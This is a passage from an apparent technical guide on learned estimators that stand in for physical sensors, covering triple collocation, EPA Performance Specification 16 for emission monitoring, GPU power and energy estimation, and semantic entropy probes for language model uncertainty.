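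Suppose interference makes the first sensor read 8 °C too high at high speed, and the motor runs at high speed half the time. This error has a variance of 16. The estimator knows the speed, so it learns the error. The difference between the estimator and the first sensor still has a variance of 14, because both contain the same error. The other two variances each grow by 16, to 37 and 41. Triple collocation now gives

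- (14 + 37 − 41)/2 = 5 for the estimator,
- (14 + 41 − 37)/2 = 9 for the first sensor,
- (37 + 41 − 14)/2 = 32 for the second sensor.

The first two results are unchanged, but the second sensor's error variance appears to have doubled. The second sensor is the only one of the three without the fault, yet the calculation attributes the whole fault to it. The estimator's true error, including its average offset of 4 °C, is about 6.1 °C instead of the 2.24 °C that the method gives. Engineers who trusted the result might well remove the second sensor.

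Balasubramaniam and Ruf point out that shared training data is common in satellite measurement. Developers often fit the algorithms for different satellites to the same reference winds, and weather models take in satellite winds that are later used to check those models. In simulations with known errors, Balasubramaniam and Ruf found that triple collocation tolerated moderate bias and unusual distributions of the true wind, but that correlated errors could make its results badly wrong.

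They also looked for correlated errors in about two million matched wind measurements from three satellite instruments and ERA5, a weather reanalysis that combines a model with past observations. They subtracted the ERA5 wind from each satellite's wind and found that the differences were correlated, even between instruments that work on different physical principles. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because any error in ERA5 enters both differences and makes them correlated even if the satellites' own errors are independent. The correlations changed when they used one of the satellites as the reference instead.

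### Satellite winds and weather balloons

A satellite project has nearly the same structure as the motor example. In *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate wind by tracking clouds and water vapour in satellite images. They work out a cloud's height by comparing views from two satellites, since a higher cloud shifts more between the two angles. The two views overlap in only about a third of the area each satellite sees, so the researchers trained a student network to reproduce the two-satellite results from one satellite's images. The student can cover the whole area. The second satellite's images are missing when the student is in use, just as the thermocouple is missing in the car.

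The reference measurements come from weather balloons. The researchers first adjusted the two-satellite system to match balloon winds, which reduced its typical difference from them by 18%. Then, on two months of data kept out of training, they used triple collocation to compare the system with the balloons and with the wind product of the US weather agency NOAA. The two-satellite winds were about 0.5 metres per second more accurate than NOAA's in the infrared bands that show water vapour, but less accurate in a longer-wavelength infrared band. They left out ERA5 because it already uses both balloon data and NOAA's winds.

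The same objection applies less strongly to the balloons, because the two-satellite system learned from them. Keeping two months out of training removes shared random errors but not systematic ones that recur. Vandal and colleagues treat each balloon as rising straight up from its station, although a balloon can drift more than 50 km during its ascent. If the system learned any error from this, triple collocation would attribute part of it to NOAA's winds. The 0.5 metres per second may therefore be somewhat too favourable. The poor result in the longer infrared band suggests that any such effect is too small to make the system look better everywhere.

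The student's winds were 1.34 metres per second less accurate than its teacher's. Researchers can keep checking the student against balloon measurements, because about 2,800 stations launch two balloons a day whether or not anyone is testing a satellite product. But the stations are on land, so this check covers few of the ocean areas that the student adds.

### Performance Specification 16

A fully independent measurement avoids most of these difficulties for as long as it is funded. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires one before it accepts a predictive emission monitoring system in place of an analyser in the exhaust. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) sets out the procedure for systems installed after 24 April 2009 to show compliance with certain federal emission limits.

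The operator first lists the system's input signals, normally at least three, and declares a minimum and maximum for each. These limits form the operating envelope, which corresponds to the operating range of a learned estimator. Estimates made outside the envelope do not count towards compliance. If the operator cannot support the declared limits with data from the system's development, the envelope shrinks to the conditions seen during the certification test. The operator must also explain how fuel, humidity and the seasons affect the estimates and, if the system is a regression model, make the training data available.

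All training must end before certification begins. A testing team then measures the exhaust with one of EPA's reference methods while the system makes its estimates. A system that must show continual compliance with a limit needs at least 27 runs, with nine each at low load, medium load and 80% to 100% of full load. A system that only reports when emissions are excessive needs nine runs in total. A run usually lasts at least 21 minutes, with seven minutes at each of three points across the stack, so 27 runs take about nine and a half hours of sampling.

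The reference method is independent of the model, but the same kind of measurement may have supplied the training targets, because EPA defines training as developing or confirming the system "against a reference method". If so, certification would reveal a fault in the analyser used for training, but not an error in the method itself.

### A relative-accuracy calculation

The main criterion is relative accuracy, which combines the average error with an allowance for chance. EPA defines it as

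RA = 100 × (|d̄| + |cc|) / R̄, where cc = t × S_d / √n.

Here d̄ is the average difference between the reference measurements and the estimates, S_d is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs and R̄ is the average reference measurement. The value of t comes from a table and is 2.306 for nine runs.

Suppose that nine runs at medium load give an average reference measurement of 120 parts per million (ppm) of nitrogen oxides, and that the system reads low by 1, 11, 3, 9, 5, 7, 5, 7 and 6 ppm. The average difference is 6 ppm and the standard deviation is 3 ppm. The allowance for chance is 2.306 × 3/√9 ≈ 2.3 ppm, so

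RA = 100 × (6 + 2.3)/120 ≈ 6.9%.

According to the current regulation, in eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 60*, the limit is 10% for estimates above 100 ppm and 20% for those between 10 and 100 ppm. Below 10 ppm, the average difference must not exceed 2 ppm. The example system passes. For compliance use, it must meet the limit at each of the three loads and go through three further tests:

- The bias test uses the runs at medium load. If the average difference exceeds the allowance for chance, the operator must multiply all future estimates by a correction factor. In the example, 6 is more than 2.3, so the factor would raise the estimates by about 5%.
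- The F-test compares the variance of the estimates with the variance of the reference measurements at each load. The system fails if the ratio exceeds a critical value, which is about 3.4 for nine runs.
- The correlation between estimates and reference measurements, over all loads together, must be at least 0.8.

The bias test is the most useful of the three for a learned estimator because it can detect a constant offset learned from the training sensor. The F-test detects estimates that vary too much, but averaging makes a learned estimator's outputs vary too little. The correlation test is easy to pass if emissions change a lot with load, since even a model that used only load would do well.

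Relative accuracy limits the average error much more tightly than the error in any single estimate. If the example system had no bias but its differences had a standard deviation of 15 ppm, the allowance for chance would be 11.5 ppm and the relative accuracy 9.6%. The system would pass, although its estimate for any one run would typically be off by an eighth of the true value.

The operator may also do more than nine runs at a load and discard up to three of them. Suppose the example had three extra runs, and an intermittent fault made the system read 30 ppm low in each. Relative accuracy would be about 16% with all twelve runs, a clear failure, but 6.9% again without those three. When an estimator's faults are intermittent, the discarded runs may be the most informative ones.

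Sandvig, Weel and Pinguet (2022), in *The uncertainty of a unique Predictive Emissions Monitoring System*, object that the specification gives no figure for a system's uncertainty. Two of them work for a company that sells such systems. They instead work out how errors in some 20 input sensors would affect the calculated emissions, which is useful but leaves out errors in the model itself. The certification runs can give a rough figure that includes those errors. After correction for bias, a new run in the example should fall within about 7 ppm of the reference measurement 95% of the time, if the load is the same and nothing has changed since the test.

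### Checks after certification

A certified system has to keep passing tests:

| Check | When | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Input sensors | Every day | Looks for faulty sensors, for example by comparing duplicates |
| Short audit | Every quarter without a yearly test | Takes at least three 30-minute measurements with a portable analyser or a reference method |
| Yearly test | Once a year | Repeats at least nine runs at normal load, without the bias, variance and correlation tests |
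| Recertification | After a failed audit or a change that could significantly affect emissions | Repeats the initial certification |

The daily check covers only the inputs, so it can find a broken thermometer but not a worn burner that leaves the input signals unchanged. Audits exist to catch faults like the worn burner. The regulation lists turbine ageing, process changes, new operating modes and changes to emission controls as reasons to recertify. The operator must recertify within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever ends first, but someone has to notice the change. Unlike rebuilding a burner, which leaves a record, ageing is gradual and may first show up in a failed audit.

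Several companies opposed this schedule when EPA proposed it, and three commenters wanted to abolish the quarterly audits. One of the three argued that predictive systems were inherently reliable. In *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), EPA replied that it knew of no data showing that the systems' accuracy was guaranteed over long periods. It did accept a suggestion to require fewer audits after good results. A system that passes every audit in its first year and the yearly test that follows can move to a single audit halfway between yearly tests, until it next fails. EPA kept the remaining audit to prevent "extended malfunctions".

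Others complained that the 10% limit was stricter than the 20% limit for analysers. EPA answered that the 20% limit dated from the 1970s and that an overwhelming majority of the predictive systems in its data could meet 10% repeatedly. Those systems were already in use, and many had presumably passed an earlier approval, so the data may not represent every system a company might build.

### What continued checks cost and what they miss

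Any learned estimator still needs occasional reference measurements after the teacher sensor is gone, and EPA's schedule includes them. Neither the input signals nor agreement between similar estimators can replace these measurements.

Three quarterly audits and one yearly test take less than eight hours of sampling, under 0.1% of the year. Most of the expense is probably in bringing people and calibrated equipment to the site. One commenter told EPA that the option of fewer audits was important for making predictive systems viable at remote sites. EPA allows portable analysers as a cheaper option. Critics doubted that an analyser accurate to 20% could confirm an estimator to within 10%, and EPA's evidence that it could was a report on only two gas-fired sources. EPA also rejected longer comparisons, which would have given more data, because they would make predictive systems "economically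 impractical". Sandvig and colleagues claim that predictive systems cost up to 50% less over their lifetime than conventional analysers, but that figure comes from a seller.

Even good audits leave long gaps between checks. Suppose the error limit is 10% and an estimator's error grows by 3 percentage points a month. The estimator passes the first quarterly audit with an error of 9% and fails the second with 18%. By then it has been over the limit for more than two and a half months. Intermittent faults are harder to find. If a fault is present on 5% of days, there is only a 19% chance that at least one of four audits on separate days will fall on a day when it is present.

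Audits can also miss entire operating conditions. The yearly test takes place at normal load, and EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2023) confirms that quarterly audits of systems that report only excess emissions do not have to cover several loads. A fault that appears only near full load could go undetected for years after certification.

A small audit can detect only large errors. In the invented motor, the average of three perfect reference measurements has a standard error of 2.24/√3 ≈ 1.3 °C, which is small enough to reveal the 8 °C shift from a worn bearing but not the sensor's 2 °C offset. Fifteen independent measurements would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 °C and would probably reveal the offset as well. Spreading them over different loads and randomly chosen dates is better than taking all fifteen on one afternoon.

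A sealed motor in a customer's car does not allow even this. The manufacturer could leave reference sensors in a few cars and follow them as they age. Twenty such cars would reveal a change that affects every motor, but a fault in 1% of motors would have only an 18% chance of appearing among them. The reference sensors should be of a different type from the thermocouple that supplied the training data, or at least calibrated against a different standard. Otherwise they may also read 2 °C high, and comparing them with the estimator would not reveal the error.

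## Estimating the power and energy use of AI hardware

Developers can measure power with a physical sensor, unlike the other quantities they want to know about AI systems. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which usually have a power sensor on the circuit board, and a meter at the wall socket can measure the whole server. But customers who share rented machines usually can't attach a meter, and nobody can meter a machine they haven't bought or a training run that has already ended. A learned estimator could help in those cases.

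### How the on-board sensor works

The current that feeds a GPU passes through a small resistor of known resistance, called a shunt. Dividing the voltage across the shunt by its resistance gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. The RTX 2060 Super, an Nvidia gaming card, has 5-milliohm shunts. If the voltage across one shunt is 50 millivolts, the current is 10 amperes, which at 12 volts means 120 watts. If the shunt's true resistance is 5% above its nominal value, the card's power reading is 5% too high at every level of power.

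Developers usually get the readings from nvidia-smi, a command-line tool included with Nvidia's driver, or from NVML, the software library behind it. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, tested the readings on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. They connected an external meter to the cards they could physically access and held each card at several steady levels of power. On each card, the relationship between the readings and the meter's measurements was almost perfectly linear, but the slope was not exactly 1. Nvidia's documentation gave an accuracy of ±5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found errors of roughly ±5%, which is 35 watts for a GPU drawing 700. The size and direction of the error varied from card to card, with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer. Some of the disagreement may come from the meter, which had a tolerance of ±0.5 amperes, or 4%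 at 12.5 amperes.

The sensor also has timing problems. Its reading changes only every 20 or 100 milliseconds, and on some GPUs it averages power over just part of that interval. To estimate the length of this averaging window, the researchers ran a program that rapidly switched the GPU between high and low power, then searched for the window that best reproduced the readings.

| GPU | New reading every | Window of each reading | Share of run time sampled |
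|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| Turing generation | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| A100 (Ampere generation) | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| Other Ampere and Ada GPUs | 100 ms | 100 ms or 1 s, depending on driver and option | 100% |
| H100 (Hopper generation), "instant" option | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| GH200 (Hopper GPU with a CPU), "instant" option | 100 ms | 20 ms for the GPU | 20% |

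In the older Kepler and Maxwell generations, the reading approaches the true value gradually after a change in power. Some of the still older Fermi GPUs had no power reading, and others estimated power from circuit activity, so that reading is a soft sensor too.

### Newer drivers and GPUs

A driver update can change what the same command reports. On most Ampere and Ada GPUs, the default power reading was a one-second average until driver version 530 changed it to a 100-millisecond average in March 2023. Later versions restored the one-second average and offered the shorter one as a separate "instant" option. An estimator that uses the reading as an input could become less accurate after an update, even if the hardware and workload stayed the same.

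The H100's default reading is also a one-second average. Yang and colleagues describe the "average" option as a running average of the "instant" one. If the H100 computes it this way, the average still misses three quarters of the run time. On the GH200, "average" covers only the GPU, while "instant" also includes the CPU and presumably the memory.

Those tests ended with the Hopper generation. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the energy use of Hopper's successor, Blackwell, in coding agents, mathematical reasoning and continuous serving. It concludes that GPU readings alone are not enough to account for a full system's energy, because they leave out parts of the server. This conclusion does not settle how long Blackwell's averaging window is. Developers with a newer GPU or driver can repeat the switching test, because it works without an external meter.

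### Which faults a model would keep

Suppose a developer trains an estimator to predict nvidia-smi power readings from a GPU's workload and clock speed. Each card's shunt has a systematic error, so an estimator trained on a single card reproduces that card's error. Training on many cards reduces the error if it is independent from card to card, as with the offsets of the motor's sensors.

The gaps in sampling cause mostly random error, but the error can last for a whole run. Suppose a program on an A100 alternates between 50 milliseconds at 400 watts and 50 milliseconds at 100 watts, for a true average of 250 watts. The sensor measures power for 25 milliseconds out of every 100, so it always samples the same part of the program's cycle. It may report 400 watts throughout one run and 100 watts throughout the next. Taking more readings within a run doesn't help, because they all share the same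 error, but the errors average out over many runs with random starting times. In tests on an A100 with a load of this period, the standard deviation of the error reached 30%. Adding a few 25-millisecond pauses, which shifted the program's cycle relative to the sensor's window, reduced it to less than 5%.

One-second averaging causes systematic error in short jobs. If a GPU idles at 50 watts and then runs at 350 watts for one second, the reading climbs steadily from 50 to 350 during that second. The true energy is 350 joules, but adding up the readings gives only 200. Every short job that starts from idle has this error, and an estimator with run time among its inputs would learn it. Longer runs avoid most of the error, as does shifting the readings back in time, as for the motor's slow sensor.

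Yang and colleagues measured how much these timing faults matter. When they ran nine ordinary programs once each and did not correct the readings, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average. They then repeated each program at least 32 times or for at least five seconds, inserted pauses where the sensor had gaps, discarded the first readings and corrected for the delay. The average error fell to 4.9%, which closely matched the cards' proportional errors. Better timing could not reduce it further, but correcting each card with the slope and offset from the external meter would have removed nearly all of it.

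### Estimating the energy of a whole server

A GPU's sensor does not cover the server's main processor, memory or power supply losses. Dutt, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction for Parallelized LLM Inference with PIE-P*, therefore trained their estimator, PIE-P, on readings from an external meter that measured the total energy of one server with four RTX A6000 GPUs. PIE-P predicts that total when a language model runs on several GPUs at once.

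Dividing a model among GPUs uses extra energy. In the most demanding arrangement, each GPU computes part of every layer, and the GPUs must combine their results before any can continue. The faster ones draw power while they wait. This exchange took 14% of the energy for a model with 7 billion parameters on two GPUs, and 35% for one with 33 billion on four. PIE-P estimates the energy of each kind of component separately, including the exchange, and combines the results with learned weights. Leaving out the waiting time raised its average error from 17.6% to 36.9%.

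PIE-P's inputs include processor and memory utilisation, clock speeds, run time, the number of requests processed together and the dimensions of the language model. They also include the GPU energy reported by NVML, so PIE-P replaces the external meter but still depends on the on-board sensor.

The 17.6% comes from a test in which every model had also supplied training data. When Dutt and colleagues left one size of a model family out of the training data, the average error for that size was between 15.8% and 24.5%. When they left out a whole family, it was between 24.1% and 27.6%. The estimator's inputs include run time and on-board energy, so somebody still has to run a new model on the server to get an estimate.

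The researchers also fitted regressions that predict the meter's total from the on-board reading alone. On model sizes left out of the fitting, their average errors were between 47.4% and 57.3%. The regressions are still trained to match the external meter, so a card that always reads 5% low adds little error. The A6000 also belongs to a group of GPUs whose readings cover all of the run time. The sensor faults described above therefore explain little of the error.

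A more likely cause is that the energy used outside the GPUs, or missed by their sensors, varies between language models. The regressions may also be too simple. The regressions' errors were between 28.5% and 44.2% even for models in the training data, and a simple regression fitted to runs of very different sizes can have large percentage errors on the small ones.

CodeCarbon, a widely used tool, was more accurate than these regressions, with an average error of 28.5% on the same server. It adds the on-board GPU reading to an estimate for the main processor and is not trained on the meter's readings. PIE-P was clearly more accurate than CodeCarbon for models it had trained on, but its average error for model families left out of training was about 26%, only slightly lower than CodeCarbon's.

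### Estimating power without running anything

There are no readings from the machine for a training run that is over or has not started. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average power of such runs on a standard server, or node, with eight H100 GPUs. Its estimator learned from power readings of whole nodes during nine training runs. Three runs took place at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which recorded power every five minutes, and six at a cloud company that recorded it about every two seconds. Each run had equal weight so that the more frequent readings would not dominate.

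The inputs are the number of arithmetic operations x that each node performs in one training step, and the type of network. The estimated power in kilowatts is

P = 1.86 + β log x / (5.11 + log x),

where β is 6.89 for transformers and 6.28 for convolutional networks, an older type common in image recognition. The published results correspond to base-10 logarithms. The 1.86 is the power of an idle node. In one run at Brookhaven, x was about 6 × 10¹⁸, so log x was 18.8 and the formula gives 7.3 kW. The measured average was 7.8 kW.

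Two other runs show that the formula's inputs miss something that affects power. Both trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and had the same number of operations per node, but the nodes averaged 7.7 kW each in a run on eight nodes and 5.9 kW each in a run on 64. The 64-node run lasted only about two minutes. Because the inputs are identical, the formula gives 7.0 kW for both runs, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

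On four workloads kept out of training, the average error was 5.39%. Newkirk and colleagues calculated the energy of each by multiplying the estimated power by the actual run time, so the test leaves out errors in predicting run time. The test was also small, and two of the four workloads closely resembled the training data. Both used the 70-billion-parameter Llama on eight nodes, and the training data contained the same model on one node and on 64. The other two workloads trained a network for medical images.

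The nodes' average power was also easy to estimate because it did not vary much. On the original nine runs, the formula's estimates were off by about 11% on average, compared with about 14% for always answering 6.6 kW, the average over those runs. Much of the practical value therefore comes from knowing that nodes draw less than their rated power. No run averaged more than 76% of the rated 10.2 kW. For a hypothetical cluster of 2,500 nodes training for 90 days, the researchers calculated an energy use of 49 gigawatt-hours with their model and 68 with the rated power.

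*WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) predicts a GPU's average power for buyers who want to compare GPUs before they have access to any. It uses the GPU's published specifications and a public description of the language model it will run. The inputs include memory bandwidth, transistor count, release year, the number of model parameters and the type of workload. An XGBoost model predicts power as a fraction of the GPU's rated power or configured limit, which makes large and small GPUs easier to compare.

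The data covered 42 language models and eight types of server GPU. The researchers left out each GPU type in turn and predicted its power draw with a model trained on the other seven. The median error was 3.4% when all requests arrived at once and kept the GPU busy, and 13.5% when requests arrived at random times, as in an online service.

The 3.4% error is only a small improvement on using the rated power as the estimate, which gives a median error of 4.4% because a busy GPU draws close to its rated power. The model helps much more with random arrivals, where rated power has an error of 26% even when scaled by the best-fitting load factor.

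Fadel Argerich and colleagues do not name the instrument that produced their power figures. If it was the on-board sensor, the reading for a left-out GPU could be 5% wrong, and an error of 3.4% would show only how well the model predicts the sensor's readings. Energy depends on time as well as power, and a second model predicts the time per token (a word or part of a word). Its median error for left-out GPUs was 24.9% when all requests arrived at once, so an estimate of energy per token would be much less accurate than the power estimate.

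### Calculating energy from operation counts

Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use an analytical method. It counts the arithmetic operations and the bits moved to and from memory, and multiplies each count by a published energy cost for an H100. The costs are 0.52 picojoules per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit. For a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 500 tokens and writes 500, the calculation is

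6 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 4.8 × 10¹³ operations,

where 6 is the assumed number of operations per parameter and token. This comes to 25 joules, or 0.0069 watt-hours. Memory traffic adds 0.0049, for a total of 0.0118 watt-hours.

The method needs no power readings when it is used, but it depends on measurements. Vartziotis and colleagues adjusted the memory calculation with factors that contain six numbers, which they fitted to energy figures that Caravaca and colleagues had published for real models. Any systematic error in those figures can pass into the factors, as it would into a learned estimator.

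The estimates differed from the published figures by 5% to 27% at four model sizes. The factors came from the same study as the published figures, so this is not an independent test. The method also estimates the same energy use for models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, although the measured figure was 30% higher for the 72-billion-parameter model.

The count of six operations is also questionable, because six is the usual figure for training, which requires a backward pass through the network. Fadel Argerich and colleagues count two operations per parameter for generating a token. The fitted factors may compensate for an overcount at the sizes used to fit them, but there is no reason to expect them to do so at other sizes. Vartziotis and colleagues write that their estimates are not intended to replace physical power measurements, and that other hardware or serving software would require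 new factors.

### Why the error figures are not comparable

| Method | Teacher sensor | Inputs | Left out of training | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-P (Dutt and colleagues) | External meter on one server | Run time, utilisation, model dimensions, on-board GPU energy | One model size | 15.8–24.5% (mean), total energy |
| Regression on the on-board reading (Dutt and colleagues) | The same meter | On-board GPU energy | One model size | 47.4–57.3% (mean), total energy |
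| H100 node model (Newkirk and colleagues) | Node power readings at two sites | Operations per node, type of network | Four workloads | 5.39% (mean), energy with known run time |
| WattGPU (Fadel Argerich and colleagues) | Not named | GPU specifications, model description, type of workload | One GPU type | 3.4% or 13.5% (median), average GPU power |
| Analytical method (Vartziotis and colleagues) | Published measurements | Model size and design, number of tokens | No independent test | 5–27% (single cases), energy per request |

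Only the first two rows can be compared directly, because they share a server, a meter and a test. WattGPU's 3.4% does not show that it is more accurate than PIE-P, because WattGPU estimates the average power of one GPU, while PIE-P estimates the energy of a whole server, including the energy used while GPUs wait for each other.

The choice of average matters as well. If five estimates are off by 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 86%, the median error is 4% and the mean is 20%. The methods were also tested on different kinds of new cases. Estimating for a new size of a familiar language model on the same server is a different task from estimating for a GPU that was never in the training data. To find out which method is best, someone would have to test them all on the same new runs against the same meter.

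### What a developer can rely on

The on-board sensor is most reliable for comparing two programs on the same card. If the card reads 5% low, it does so for both programs, so their order is right as long as the runs are long enough to avoid the timing faults. With two cards, one may read 5% high and the other 5% low, so a difference of less than about 10% between them may not be real.

Estimates can also rank different types of GPU when the differences are large. In the data behind WattGPU, an A30 running a lightly used service with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model draws 43% less power than an H100 and still responds quickly enough. A typical error of 13.5% would not usually hide such a gap. Across all left-out GPUs with random arrivals, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.76, so about 88% of pairs were in the right order, compared with about 80% when ranking by rated power alone.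 Developers can reasonably use such a ranking to decide which two or three GPUs to test.

Estimates of total energy over long runs are fairly reliable if the run time is known and the hardware resembles the training data. Timing errors largely average out over weeks, and the shunt errors of thousands of cards partly cancel. Leaving out the energy used outside the GPUs causes an error that does not cancel, so a total for the whole system needs node-level readings or a model trained on them. An error of 5% to 10% is small enough for planning a power supply. For a bill or a public report, the operator can put calibrated meters on a sample of nodes for reference measurements, which are hard to get inside a sealed motor.

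Estimates for single requests are much less reliable, because many requests last less time than the sensor needs to respond and a GPU usually processes several at once. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter must read 128 billion bits from memory to generate each token. At 11.68 picojoules per bit, that uses 1.5 joules per token, or about 0.21 watt-hours for 500 tokens, which is nearly 18 times the analytical estimate for the whole request. If 256 requests share each reading of the parameters, the energy per request falls to about 0.0008 watt-hours. The number of other requests can therefore affect a request's energy use more than anything about the request itself, and the customer who sends it cannot see that number.

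Fadel Argerich and colleagues cite measurements in which GPUs in online services used between 7% and 65% of their energy while no computation was running. A better sensor would not settle whether to count this idle energy towards the requests, because that is an accounting choice. A developer who needs a figure per request can divide the energy metered over a long period by the number of requests served, and state whether the total includes idle time.

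## Estimating a language model's uncertainty from its hidden states

The teacher sensor here is the semantic entropy test, since no device measures a language model's uncertainty. The test involves asking the model the same question several times, which takes five to ten times as much computation as answering it once. That is too much for many products, so a developer might run the test on a few thousand questions, train a probe to predict the results from the model's hidden states, and use only the probe afterwards.

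### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023. Measuring it takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten. The model picks each token at random, roughly according to the probabilities it has computed, so the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer.
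3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six answers fall into one group, three into another and one into a third, it is 0.90. If all ten differ in meaning, it is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Without the grouping, a model that gave the same answer in five different wordings would appear uncertain.

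### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced probes that estimate semantic entropy. Their questions came from four datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine and web searches. For each question, the language model wrote one answer, always choosing the most probable next token, and the researchers saved its hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy.

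The probe is a logistic regression that predicts from the hidden states whether a question's entropy is high or low. The threshold between the two groups keeps the entropy values within each group as close together as possible. The probe was trained on about 2,000 questions with short answers, or 1,000 with full-sentence answers.

A language model computes a hidden state for every token at each layer, so the researchers had to choose which ones to read. They compared all layers at two positions, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. A probe on the last token of the question gives an estimate before the model starts to answer.

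The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "high" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "low" one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Probes on the last token of the answer scored between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and probes on the last token of the question did slightly worse. Later layers gave better results for short answers, but for full sentences the best layer was often in the middle, perhaps because the last layers mostly reflect the next word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues also found in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) that probes could recover labels based on semantic entropy and did better at deeper layers.

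Kossen and colleagues also tested the probe on trivia questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer. Adding the passages lowered the average semantic entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had never been trained on questions with passages. The questions were the same with and without the passages, so the probe cannot have relied only on their topics.

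### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Most developers want to know whether an answer is wrong, so Kossen and colleagues also tested how well the probes ranked wrong answers above right ones. They compared these probes with correctness probes, which use the same kind of hidden states but learn from labels for whether the answer matched a reference answer.

The two kinds of probe did about equally well on the datasets used for training. The entropy probe's AUROC was between 0.020 lower and 0.028 higher, depending on the model. When the researchers trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three, the entropy probe had a higher AUROC for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly was still more accurate than either probe.

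Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the entropy probe's advantage. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so it may be easier to read from the hidden states than correctness, which also depends on facts about the world. A correctness probe may also learn which subjects the model is good at. If the model often gets sports questions wrong, a probe trained on trivia can learn to predict errors on sports questions, but this does not help with biomedical questions. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

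### Errors from sampling

The labels themselves contain errors. Ten answers are a small sample, and the simple formula underestimates entropy on average. The table shows the exact average estimates for a model that gives each of several meanings with equal probability.

| Equally likely meanings | True entropy (nats) | Average reading from ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
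| 4 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.24 |

The reading is too low because a small sample nearly always looks less even than the distribution it was drawn from, and it may miss some meanings. A common approximation puts the shortfall at (K − 1)/(2N) for K meanings and N answers. With four meanings and ten answers this is 0.15 nats, which would make the average reading 1.24, slightly above the exact average. With 100 meanings the reading saturates, since ten answers cannot give more than 2.30 nats.

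Individual readings also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.14 nats when four meanings are equally likely. A probe trained on the entropies with squared error and enough data would average out this variation but not the shortfall, so at best it would estimate 1.22 nats instead of the true 1.39. The shortfall matters little if a developer only wants to rank questions, because a higher true entropy still gives a higher average reading in the table, but it matters more if the developer wants the entropy itself.

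Rare answers cause a similar problem. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, all ten samples agree in 35% of tests and the reading is 0. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find such answers without taking many more samples. The method replaces the words that matter most to the meaning of the first answer, lets the model complete the sentence, and corrects for the deliberate choice of words. On one dataset, ten answers produced this way contained 74% more distinct meanings than ten random samples.

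### Errors from grouping and from the formula

The model that groups the answers can also make mistakes. Suppose ten answers mean the same thing, but the model puts seven short answers in one group and three full sentences in another. The reading is 0.61 nats instead of 0. If the model wrongly merges two different dates, the reading is too low. Some kinds of question probably lead to more grouping mistakes than others, and the hidden states contain information about the kind of question, so the probe can learn the mistakes, as the motor's estimator learned the loose connector's fault.

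Aichberger and colleagues also found an error in the original software for semantic entropy. It added up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and then calculated

−(1/M) Σ ln pₘ,

where M is the number of groups. This gives every group the same weight, whereas entropy weights each group by its probability. If two groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct entropy is 0.33 nats, but this formula gives 1.20, which is more than any two groups can have.

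The correction's effect depended on the dataset. Aichberger and colleagues measured how well each formula ranked wrong answers above right ones for four language models, with ten answers per question. On about 800 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the original formula had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.51, no better than guessing, and the corrected one had between 0.78 and 0.90. On two larger datasets, the correction raised the AUROC by only 0.014 to 0.027.

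This error is systematic, so a probe trained on readings from the original formula would reproduce it. Kossen and colleagues computed their labels without the error, using the share of answers in each group as that group's probability and weighting the groups correctly.

Developers can find such errors more easily than the manufacturer of a sealed motor can, because they can repeat the test whenever they like. Sampling ten extra answers for a random 1% of questions adds about 10% to computation and lets them keep comparing the probe with new readings. For a few hundred questions, they could sample 100 answers each, which reduces the shortfall in estimated entropy to about 0.015 nats when the answers have four possible meanings. More samples would not correct mistakes in grouping answers by meaning, but people could check some of the groups by hand.

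### The effect of yes/no labels

Turning the entropy into a yes/no label changes what the probe learns. Suppose the threshold is 1.2 nats and the model gives four meanings with equal probability. The true entropy is 1.39 nats, so the label should be "high". But an entropy estimated from ten answers exceeds 1.2 only 66% of the time, so about a third of such questions are labeled "low". Even with unlimited data, the probe would learn a probability of 0.66 for "high" instead of 1. The threshold turns random error in the entropy into flipped labels, which distort an estimator's probabilities as a technician's mistakes do.

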